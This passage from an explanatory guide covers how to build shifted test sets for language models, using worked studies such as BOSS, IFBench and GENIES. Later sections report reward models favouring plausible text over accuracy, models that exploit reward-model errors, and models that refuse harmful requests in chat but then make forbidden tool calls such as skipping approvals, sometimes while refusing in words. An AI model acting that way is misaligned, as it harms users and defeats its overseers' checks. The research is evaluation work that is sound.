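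Results also depend on which sentence lengths are held out. For the two tasks that used BERT, an older pretrained model, Søgaard and colleagues tried holding out all sentences of a few randomly chosen lengths, so that training still included both shorter and longer ones. The results were 0.554 for word classification and 0.798 for swapped words, close to those on the datasets' standard splits (0.520 and 0.800). When every test sentence was longer than any in training, they were 0.232 and 0.695. Both tests use unseen lengths, but the firm that worries about long questions needs the second kind, because only that one tests lengths beyond the training range.

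These models are small and old by current standards, and some had no pretraining, so the size of their drops won't carry over to an instruction-tuned model.

### A random training set of the same size

Cutting a dataset makes the training data both smaller and less varied. A model trained on the short half of the firm's questions is trained on half as many examples and no long ones. To separate the two effects, the tester trains a control model on a random sample of the same size, drawn from the whole collection except the test items, and runs both models on the same tests.

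Say the firm has 40,000 questions and holds back 1,000 short ones and 1,000 long ones for testing. The percentages of good answers below are invented.

| Training set | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 short questions | 74% | 58% |
| 19,000 random questions | 72% | 66% |
| All 38,000 questions | 76% | 71% |

The model trained on short questions has a generalisation gap of 16 points. The random control has a gap of 6 points even though it trained on questions of every length, which means that long questions are harder. On long questions, the short-question model scores 8 points below the control, and this difference is the effect of leaving long questions out of training. It scores 13 points below the model trained on everything, but 5 of those points come from halving the training data.

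Søgaard and colleagues included such a control when they split data by date. They trained three headline writers of the same design on news from 1994 to 2003: one on the older half, one on the newer half, and one on a random half. Each had between 1.63 and 1.76 million training examples, and all three wrote headlines for articles from 2004. On ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with the real headline, the random half scored 0.409, the newer half 0.413 and the older half 0.346. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.302, so training on old news removed more than half of the improvement over copying, and training set size can't explain the loss.

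Spelling was part of the reason. News agencies increasingly wrote "US" where they had written "U.S.", and the model trained on older news wrote "US" less often. The right answer had changed along with the articles, so splitting the data by date produced more than a covariate shift. A firm that changed its support policy in the second year would have the same problem.

The random control has as many examples as the cut set but more variety. If a model trained on questions about one product does worse on a second product than a model trained on the control, the cause may be the difference between the products or the lack of variety in training. Training another model on an equally narrow set, about a third product that resembles the second, would help to tell these causes apart.

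### Filtering the training set and keeping the test fixed

The tester can also keep the test set fixed and change the training data. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) did this with MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. It fine-tuned models on 30,000 problems selected to differ from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a random 30,000 as a control, then scored the models on GSM8K's standard test set. Since every model answered the same questions, differences in difficulty between test sets could not affect the comparison.

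They made three selections, each with its own measure of how far a problem lies from GSM8K:

- For complexity, they took the difference between the problem's number of solution steps and the GSM8K average, in standard deviations. The sign doesn't matter, so unusually short and unusually long solutions both count as shifted.
- For answer scale, they sorted answers by size and scored each problem as one minus the share of GSM8K answers in the same size range.
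- For topic, they compared the problem's keywords, $K_{\text{item}}$, with the top 20 keywords of GSM8K, $K_{\text{GSM}}$:

$$\text{topic shift} = \frac{|K_{\text{item}} \setminus K_{\text{GSM}}|}{|K_{\text{item}} \cup K_{\text{GSM}}|}$$

The numerator is the number of the problem's keywords that are not on the GSM8K list, and the denominator is the number of distinct keywords in the two sets combined.

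The topic measure can rate a problem as further from GSM8K because it has more keywords, even when some of them are on the list. A problem with 5 keywords, none of them on the list, scores 5/25, or 0.20. A problem with 12 keywords, 4 of them on the list, scores 8/28, or about 0.29, so it counts as further from GSM8K. If longer problems have more keywords, the topic filter partly selects for length.

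The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training set | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 64.4 |
| Random 30,000 | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Shifted in topic | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Shifted in complexity | 36.6 | 79.5 |
| Shifted in answer scale | 38.7 | 79.1 |

The largest drop from the control is 2.6 points, for Llama 2 with the complexity filter. For Qwen2.5, no drop exceeds 0.6 points.

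Liang and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to these shifts, but the shifts may have been small. They describe the filters without giving a cut-off, so we can't tell how different the selected problems were, and they call this a shift within one family of data rather than a transfer between separate sources. Qwen2.5 also solved 64% of the problems before any fine-tuning, so the choice of training data had less room to affect the results. The three runs used identical training data, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different random sample of 30,000.

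Training sets with equal numbers of problems can still provide different amounts of training, because a filter that favours long solutions gives the model more steps to learn from. In a separate experiment with chains of operations on symbols, Liang and colleagues matched sets by the number of steps, so they treated 5,000 one-step problems and 1,666 three-step problems as about the same amount of data. The firm with short and long questions could similarly match the number of words.

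### Holding out whole types of task

To test whether a model can carry out a kind of request it never trained on, the tester sorts the training datasets by type of task, removes one whole type, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the type removed. The first well-known test of this sort used FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model from Google.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues collected 62 datasets for FLAN and sorted them into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. Some earlier work had called a dataset unseen if it was missing from training. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if every dataset in every cluster it belonged to was missing from training, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. They tested ten types of task, and one round of instruction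 tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, so ten rounds would take around 600 hours.

FLAN did better than GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither received worked examples in the prompt. Comparing FLAN with its own pretrained model is more informative because it isolates the effect of instruction tuning. The benefit was large for some held-out task types, but FLAN beat the pretrained model on only three of the seven tasks that involved commonsense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of those seven tasks ask the model to finish a sentence, which pretraining already teaches.

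Tasks in different clusters can still overlap. In natural language inference, for example, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is close to deciding whether each follows from the other. Wei and colleagues therefore left the paraphrase cluster out of training when they tested inference, and left the inference cluster out when they tested paraphrase detection. When they tested a cluster that combined reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning, they left out both the reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning clusters.

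A held-out task can also leak into training through templates that reverse another task, which is harder to spot. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and up to three of them reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset could supply requests to write a film review as well as requests to classify one. A tester who holds out a writing task by removing the writing clusters would leave these requests in the training data, because they are in a cluster named after classification.

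Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, used a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 researchers and students. They chose 12 types by hand to hold out for testing, covering 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages. They also removed any training task that came from the same original dataset as a test task, because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset, such as answering its questions, paraphrasing them or rating their quality. A model trained to paraphrase a question has already been trained on some of the text used to test it.

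The rule left 757 training tasks for the English test. For the test in other languages, it removed 191 of the 1,462 tasks outside the held-out types, leaving 1,271.

On the English test, their 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference answer, while OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 52.1. Wang and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether InstructGPT was trained on similar tasks, so the test tasks are known to be held out only for their own model. They also fine-tuned an oracle model on 1,000 examples of each test task. Its score of 74.3 shows how much room for improvement remained for a model given only instructions.

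The test in other languages shows why simple baselines are useful. A baseline that copies the answer from one of the examples in the prompt scored 50.3, and GPT-3 scored 51.3. Without that baseline, GPT-3's score would look respectable for unfamiliar tasks.

Changing the form of the instructions can lower a model's score more than changing the task. In further experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues varied whether the prompt contained a definition of the task, worked examples or both. A model trained with two examples per prompt scored 49.3 on the held-out tasks when the test prompts also had two examples, but 22.4 on the same tasks when the prompts had only a definition. A tester who borrows held-out tasks from another collection needs to put them in the training prompt format, or the score will reflect the change in format as well as the change in task.

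#### When few types of task are left

Holding out a task type was practical when developers trained on a few dozen datasets. A current training mixture may include mathematics, programming, translation, summarising, safety and general conversation, and most familiar tests fall under one of these. The FLAN datasets and *Super-NaturalInstructions* are public, so later developers can train on all of them, including the held-out types. Someone testing a finished model can't remove a task type from its training data, and retraining a large model without one is expensive. General conversation data poses the biggest problem, because a collection of real requests is likely to contain some examples of almost every common task, without labels to help the tester find them.

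Developers can still reserve some tests for the finished model and use a separate development set to choose data and settings. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe, reports that its developers created separate development and test sets for evaluation and removed contaminated items from public training datasets.

The separation matters because choosing the option with the best test score tends to select for luck, which is also why Kirk and colleagues didn't choose their learning rates by the news score. If a developer tries 20 equally good data mixtures, and chance moves each score by about 1 point (one standard deviation), the best score will on average be nearly 2 points above the mixtures' true level. This advantage disappears on a test the developer hasn't used to make the choice.

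A test that played no part in the developer's choices can still contain familiar tasks. For example, the model may have trained on thousands of algebra problems similar to those in a fresh test set. A good score on that set is evidence that the developer didn't tune the recipe to particular tests. But it doesn't show that the model handles a new type of task unless someone also establishes that the type was missing from training.

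### Taking a second dataset for the same task

The simplest way to build a shifted test set is to train on one dataset and test on another that somebody else collected for the same task, as Kirk and colleagues did with Reddit posts and news articles. The training set stays whole, so it needs no equal-size control, and the tester can try the same trained model on every dataset available for the task. The texts differ in all the ways that real sources differ, which makes the test more realistic, but the tester can't tell which difference caused a drop in performance.

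Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier researchers had often picked their out-of-distribution test dataset because it was popular. IMDb and SST, a common pair for sentiment analysis, both contain film reviews. Yuan and Chen's team proposed a procedure for choosing datasets and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks. Each task has one dataset for training and in-distribution testing and three for out-of-distribution testing.

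They first gathered candidate datasets from public catalogues. For training they wanted a large, varied dataset, and for sentiment they chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product. They then measured how similar in meaning the other candidates were to the training set by comparing averaged vectors, as Janiak and colleagues later did. To avoid near-duplicates, they took at most one dataset from each kind of source. Finally, they trained a model, usually T5-large, on the chosen dataset, scored it on every candidate, and prioritized those on which it did worst.

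Scores drop sharply on the finished benchmark. Averaged over the three OOD datasets, the score fell from 90.9 to 57.5 for sentiment, from 89.4 to 45.5 for natural language inference, from 79.9 to 54.2 for recognising names, and from 93.1 to 50.8 for answering questions about a passage. For detecting toxic comments, it fell from 87.2 to 63.4 in one of the paper's tables and from 88.6 to 59.6 in another.

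So Yuan and colleagues did choose datasets partly because a model scored badly on them. Their reason was that an easy benchmark soon stops being useful. But it means that the gaps measure how far performance can fall on the harder datasets available, and say little about the cost of an ordinary change of source. For sentiment, they published the results for all the candidates:

| Candidate | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy | In BOSS |
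|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Product reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

Average accuracy over all six datasets is 75.0%, which is 15.9 points below the 90.9% on Amazon. Over the three chosen datasets, it is 57.5%, or 33.5 points below Amazon.

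Not all of the difference comes from picking low scores. The rule of one dataset per source excluded DSC and Yelp, which contain product reviews like the training data, and there was only one candidate each for tweets and for deliberately difficult sentences. The rule about scores had a real choice to make only between the two sets of film reviews. SST was slightly less similar to Amazon than IMDb, and the model did 17.5 points worse on it. With IMDb in its place, the average gap would have been 27.6 points, so that one choice added about 6 points. (IMDb also has no neutral reviews, which probably makes it easier.)

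By Yuan and colleagues' own measure, DynaSent is closer to the training data than Yelp or either set of film reviews, yet it has the lowest accuracy. Its sentences were chosen or written to be hard for models, so the low score may have more to do with difficulty than with distance from Amazon reviews. Several of the other tasks include a dataset made in a similar way. On one of these, ANLI, the model scored 36.2%, barely better than guessing among the three possible answers. A score that close to chance can't show whether some other shift would have been worse.

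Selecting datasets by one model's errors also affects comparisons with other models. Yuan and colleagues used T5-large to help choose the datasets, then compared larger models against its scores on them. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 82.9% on Amazon reviews, below T5-large, but averaged 71.4% on the three OOD datasets, well above T5-large. It may well generalise better, but datasets picked for being hard for T5-large will tend to favour any model that makes different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of these datasets may have been in text-davinci-003's pretraining data.

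A tester can avoid much of the bias from selecting datasets by model score by choosing them by source, date or labelling rules before running any model on them. If the test has to be hard, the tester can use one model to select the datasets and then evaluate unrelated models on them. Publishing the scores on the rejected candidates, as Yuan and colleagues did for sentiment, lets readers work out how the selection affected the results.

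Labels also need checking, because the standard for a good answer may differ between datasets, as it did between Reddit and news summaries. Yuan and colleagues had to convert the sentiment datasets to a common scale of positive, negative and neutral. In the legal dataset for recognising names, every specifically legal term is labelled "miscellaneous".

### Which construction suits which claim

| Claim | Construction | What else it needs |
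|---|---|---|
| The model will still work next year | Cut by date | A random training set of the same size, and a test period later than the pretraining data |
| The model handles a product or topic missing from its fine-tuning data | Hold out one category | The same control, and a repeat with other categories |
| The model handles longer or more complex prompts | Cut by a measured property, with test values beyond the training range | The same control, scored on the same test prompts |
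| The model has no serious weak spot within this kind of data | Hold out clusters of similar texts | Several clusters, and a look at what each contains |
| The model carries out kinds of task it never trained on | Hold out whole types of task | Removal of related tasks and shared source datasets, and a new training run for each type |
| The model works on text from another source | Use a second dataset | A choice made before seeing any scores, and matching rules for what counts as a good answer |

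## Writing new test instructions for a chosen shift

The software firm's records don't label questions that raise several problems at once, so splitting the records can't produce a test set of such questions. Someone has to write one, as Kirk and colleagues did with Sequential Instructions. Writing instructions is also necessary when a setting is too new for anyone to have collected requests in it, such as when a model has just gained access to a payment system. Testing how a model handles rewording requires pairs of prompts that make exactly the same request in different words, which real users seldom supply.

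### Changing one property of an instruction

The tester starts by writing down the one property to change and everything that must stay the same. The table shows a single instruction changed in three ways, each time followed by the same customer e-mail.

| Property changed | Instruction | Does the old reference answer still serve? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Summarise the customer's e-mail below in one sentence. | Yes |
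| Wording | Using a single sentence, give the main point of the e-mail below from a customer. | Yes |
| Style | hey can u sum up this customer email for me, 1 sentence pls | Yes |
| Task | Write a one-sentence reply to the customer's e-mail below. | No |

Rewording an instruction can easily change more than intended. For example, "Briefly summarise the customer's e-mail below" drops the original limit of one sentence, so a two-sentence answer that used to be wrong is now right. Changing the task always changes what counts as a good answer, and usually changes the difficulty too.

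Next, a language model or people write the items. Using a model is far cheaper, but all its items reflect the same writing habits. The tester then removes duplicates, items without a clear answer, and items that changed anything listed as fixed.

The filter can distort the result. *RoParQ* (2025) used proprietary models to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, then filtered them to target "the precise weakness of current LLMs". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a drop in performance on the resulting set will overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, much as BOSS overstated the effect of an ordinary change of source.

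Finally, people compare a sample of the new items with the originals, preferably without being told which property was supposed to change. They can list every difference they notice and decide whether the same answer would still be right. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if 11% of the items are faulty, a checker who looks at 25 of them will find no fault about one time in 20 (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05).

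### Rewording requests and questions

Rewording is the mildest of these shifts, but it still lowered the scores of early instruction-tuned models. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions for known types of task. Sun and colleagues tested three families of models whose instruction-tuning data are public, so they could compare the students' phrasings with ones the models had seen in training.

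The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from the varied BIG-bench Lite collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns average MMLU with three groups of BIG-bench tasks.

| Model | MMLU, seen phrasings | MMLU, new phrasings | All, seen phrasings | All, new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 48.1 | 47.5 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
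| Alpaca (7 billion) | 41.9 | 39.7 | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 48.3 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 53.2 | 52.7 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| Alpaca (13 billion) | 47.8 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The average drop in the last two columns is 3.8 points, though the paper's text reports more than five. Results also varied more across the new phrasings. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation across phrasings rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points, so a tester who tried only one new phrasing could have found almost no drop or a large one. Across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the drop did not shrink as model size increased.

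On MMLU the average drop was only 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the new MMLU phrasings were closer to the seen ones, and measurements of the model's internal representations support this. But the seen phrasings were also all generic, such as a request to pick a category for a text. The students wrote generic instructions for MMLU too, but task-specific ones for BIG-bench. The BIG-bench comparison therefore changed both how familiar the instructions were and how specific they were.

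A further experiment tested the larger Flan-T5 with instructions seen in training but meant for a different task. Across seven BIG-bench datasets, its average accuracy was higher with these than with correct instructions in new words. The wrong instructions required the same form of answer as the correct ones. The model may have inferred the task from the question and the answer options, and used the instruction mainly to recognise a familiar format.

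Two years later, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, rewording the questions instead of the instructions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, they had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept the answer options in their original order because models can be sensitive to their order. Across 34 models, scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

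The stable ranking is less reassuring than it seems because the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and only a very large effect would reorder models that far apart. Six of them scored 24%, about what guessing gives with four options, and had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as if they always picked the same option whatever the question. If they did, rewording couldn't lower their scores.

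The paraphrasing may also have changed more than the wording, because Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. HellaSwag, which supplied 28% of the paraphrases, tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage. If the paraphrase completes the passage, the correct option may no longer fit. Lunardi and colleagues validated their paraphrases, but a tester who reuses this method should check such items separately.

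### New rules for the answer

Users often add rules about the form of an answer, such as a maximum length or a word to include. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models follow such rules, using 25 types that a short program can check. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports that it contains about 540 instructions. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Developers had started to generate training data from IFEval's list of rules by then, so the benchmark had become an in-distribution test for many models.

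In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote IFBench to test whether skill at following verifiable instructions extended to new rules. They collected 58 new rules, some from people who use language models and some they wrote themselves to test basic skills such as counting and copying. One rule requires two statements for every question in the answer, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. They attached most of the rules to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so that both the rule and the prompt would be new. Annotators checked that each rule suited its prompt, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The test has 300 prompts.

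GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models when the paper appeared, scored below 50% on IFBench. Results from smaller models give a more precise contrast with IFEval. In the table, "rule training" means RLVR on prompts with rules attached, where the model is rewarded for obeying the rules.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters), after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
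| Tülu 3, after SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 55.6 |
| The same Tülu 3 DPO model, after rule training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (7 billion parameters) | 74.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 |
| The same Qwen2.5 model, after rule training | 89.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's rules. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores, but the researchers also chose IFBench's rules to be challenging. Writing only words of prime length would be difficult even for a model that had practised it. An oracle model trained on IFBench's rules would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

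Another of their experiments isolates unfamiliarity better by keeping the rules the same and changing only the numbers in them, for example training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range from the test range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better.

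The new rules also change the result of a comparison between training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu DPO model further with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same prompts and checking programs for both. On the familiar rules in IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7% and DPO 79.7%. On the unfamiliar rules in IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts out of 300. There is little sign that GRPO's clear advantage on familiar rules extended to unfamiliar ones.

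A model can follow the rules in a prompt without answering the question. In one training prompt, the task was to find the price that would maximise a flower shop's profit, with added rules about the response's keywords, length and highlighting. The rule-trained model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no solution. Rule training improved the Tülu model's IFBench score but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Testing on IFBench alone would have missed this decline.

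Smaller changes to IFEval also cause failures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a fully automated pipeline to generate "cousin prompts", which resemble IFEval items but differ in small details, and a code-assisted checker to test whether they were valid. Across 46 models, success on one prompt often did not carry over to its cousins. An average score can hide this, because a model that passes 80 of 100 originals and 80 of their 100 cousins may have passed both versions of as many as 80 items or as few as 60.

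### Training on one distribution and testing on another

In the designs so far, the tester writes new items for existing models. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, instead built 69 pairs of datasets, fine-tuning a model on one dataset in each pair and testing it on the other. The models were reward models built on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Each model had to choose the better of two answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

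They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. To separate poor generalisation from lack of ability, they also fine-tuned on up to 650 examples from the test distribution or a cleaned version of it. They then divided one accuracy by the other:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the test distribution after training on the other distribution, and $T$ is the best accuracy they could reach by training on the test distribution. A model that scores 60% where 80% is possible has an elicitation of 75%.

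Clymer and colleagues call many of the pairs extreme shifts, meaning large changes in subject, difficulty or language. The model handled these surprisingly well. After training on Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions, an elicitation of 87%. Training on ordinary Python also gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of Python.

The other pairs are "probing" shifts, designed to expose particular mistakes. The next table shows probing test results for models trained on the same kinds of narrow subject. The third column of numbers is $T$, and all figures are percentages.

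| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Picking the likelier answer | Accuracy after training on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer to a science question | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
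| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Temptation to repeat a user's mistake | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

When asked for an unhelpful answer, the history model chose the helpful one about 88% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. It was capable of the task, since training on such requests gave 100% accuracy. But in the history questions, following an instruction never conflicted with being helpful.

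A large shift can be a weaker test than a small one. Moving from Python to ordinary history questions changes the subject, but the answer that follows the instruction is still accurate, helpful and similar to text on the web, so a model that learned to reward any of these qualities will do well. Asking for a wrong answer is a much smaller change, but it distinguishes a model that rewards obedience from one that rewards accuracy.

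Clymer and colleagues suggest that their models favoured answers that sound like a typical writer of internet text, instead of judging whether an answer follows the instruction. The second column of numbers in the table shows the accuracy of a rule that uses the original LLaMA, without fine-tuning, to pick whichever answer is more probable word for word. Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but picked the correct answer on only 66%.

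The models may not have learned to judge probability itself. If they had, the models whose training data most rewarded probable answers should have made mistakes most like the rule's, but that correlation was weak (0.2). Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning more easily picks up qualities common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, but Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence for this.

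For some shifts, a few training examples were enough to correct the mistake. Replacing about 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution often completely changed the result. But when the better answer in training was always the shorter one, the model continued to prefer short answers even after 10% of the examples contradicted this.

Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not apply to models that write answers. The results still matter for RLHF, because a model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit whatever the reward model wrongly rewards.

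### From chat to tools

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may later be given tools that send money or change records. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals carry over to this setting. They wrote 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, in groups of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and a more insistent or manipulative prompt. Half of the prompts are harmless, to check that the models still do legitimate work.

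Each field has five tools, for example one that transfers money and one that changes a student's grade. A program checks every tool call for forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or filling in an approval field with "skip_approval". This avoids having to judge the call's intent. The checks also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests.

The main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden action once the model had tools. Qwen3, for instance, refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, and made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289. The table shows results for the ordinary tool prompts as percentages.

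| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | 75.3 | 51.9 | 39 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 43.5 | 28.7 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 76.0 | 22.9 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 63.3 | 13.2 | 3 |
| Command R (7 billion) | 66.7 | 9.8 | 4 |

Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. Testing only in chat would have missed this difference. Safety reminders in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, helped Gemma a lot but barely helped Mistral.

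Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low figure does not mean that it chose its actions carefully. A test of refusals needs harmless requests as well, because without them a model that never uses its tools would get a perfect score.

The three versions of a request differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so some failures may come from the new wording. A fourth version, with tools available but the original chat wording, would help to separate the two effects. The comparison between models is also less reliable than it looks, because each model is scored on the requests it refused. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests is scored on an easier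 or harder set than the others.

Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguishes harmful from harmless chat prompts. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. Weaker recognition of harm therefore explains only part of the failure.

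Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same mismatch in all six frontier models they tested across six regulated fields, so the failure is not limited to these fairly small models. Sometimes a model refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action in the same response, and 219 such cases remained even with safety reminders.

Neither study establishes that tools were new to the models, and many developers now train models on tool use. The training data may instead have lacked examples that combine tools with harmful requests. This is an assumed shift. The results show that refusals differ between the two settings, but not which gap in the training data is responsible.

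### Faults that written items share

When one model writes many of the items, its style can reveal which answers are correct. Clymer and colleagues generated or partly generated most of their datasets with ChatGPT, and in many of them ChatGPT wrote only the worse answer of each pair. A reward model could then choose correctly by recognising ChatGPT's prose. If the Python and history datasets shared this clue, it would make generalisation across extreme shifts look better than it is. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but agreement on labels can't reveal this kind of clue. The check did find a cruder clue in a programming item, whose comments marked where the bugs were. Having the same writer produce both answers removes the problem.

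The style of the model that writes the paraphrases also limits what a rewording test covers. GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases for Lunardi and colleagues and was one of the 34 models they tested, so the paraphrases may have been easier for it than for the other models. Its rewordings are likely to be tidier than a hurried message from a customer. Adding a second generator and a few hundred paraphrases written by people would show whether the result depends on who or what wrote the paraphrases.

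New test items can also be close copies of the training data. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new rules for training and 58 for testing, and the two sets overlap, although they were described as separate. Both include a rule that a keyword must appear at a specified position in a specified sentence. Both also include a rule to copy a span of text by its position, counted in characters for training and in words for testing. This overlap doesn't affect the scores of models that other developers had trained, but it may account for some of the improvement from rule training. Sequential Instructions has a related weakness, because it came from a variant of the procedure that produced the training prompts. Searching for near-identical templates before training would find the most obvious cases.

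Items written to be easy to check may be unlike anything a user would ask. Pyatkin and colleagues admit that their rules can seem "unnatural or contrived", because many rules that matter to users, such as a request for a friendly tone, have no simple check. *AGENTIF* (2025) took its 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,717 tokens and about 12 rules each, and the best model followed every rule in fewer than 30% of them. But these realistic items change several things at once, including the prompt's length and the number of rules. A model that obeyed each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 12 only 28% of the time, even if none of the rules were new to it.

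## Checking that the test set has shifted, and only as intended

A finished test set may be closer to the training data than the tester intended, or differ from it in ways nobody planned. To check, the tester can measure the distance between the two sets of prompts, search for duplicates, work out whether one set is harder, and compare the quality of the answers used for scoring.

A study of real chatbot prompts makes a good worked case, because its headline result is hard to interpret without these checks. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, present a framework called LENS. It uses the conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected for *WildChat* by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they typed. Seegmiller and Preum took the first prompt and first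 answer from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal parts that they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month answers prompts from a later month.
- By user group, with an IP address standing in for a user. The groups depend on when the user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, using nine cities, states and regions, among them California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

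This gave 192 splits, each pairing a training set with a test set from a different month, group or place. They fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each split, they compared the resulting model with an oracle model fine-tuned on data from the test distribution. GPT-4o chose the better of the two models' answers to each of 100 test prompts.

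The table gives averages over the three pretrained models. The last column shows how often the model trained on other data lost to, beat and tied with the oracle, as percentages of their comparisons.

| Splits | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost / won / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 44 / 37 / 16 |
| 56 by user group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 87 / 2 / 9 |
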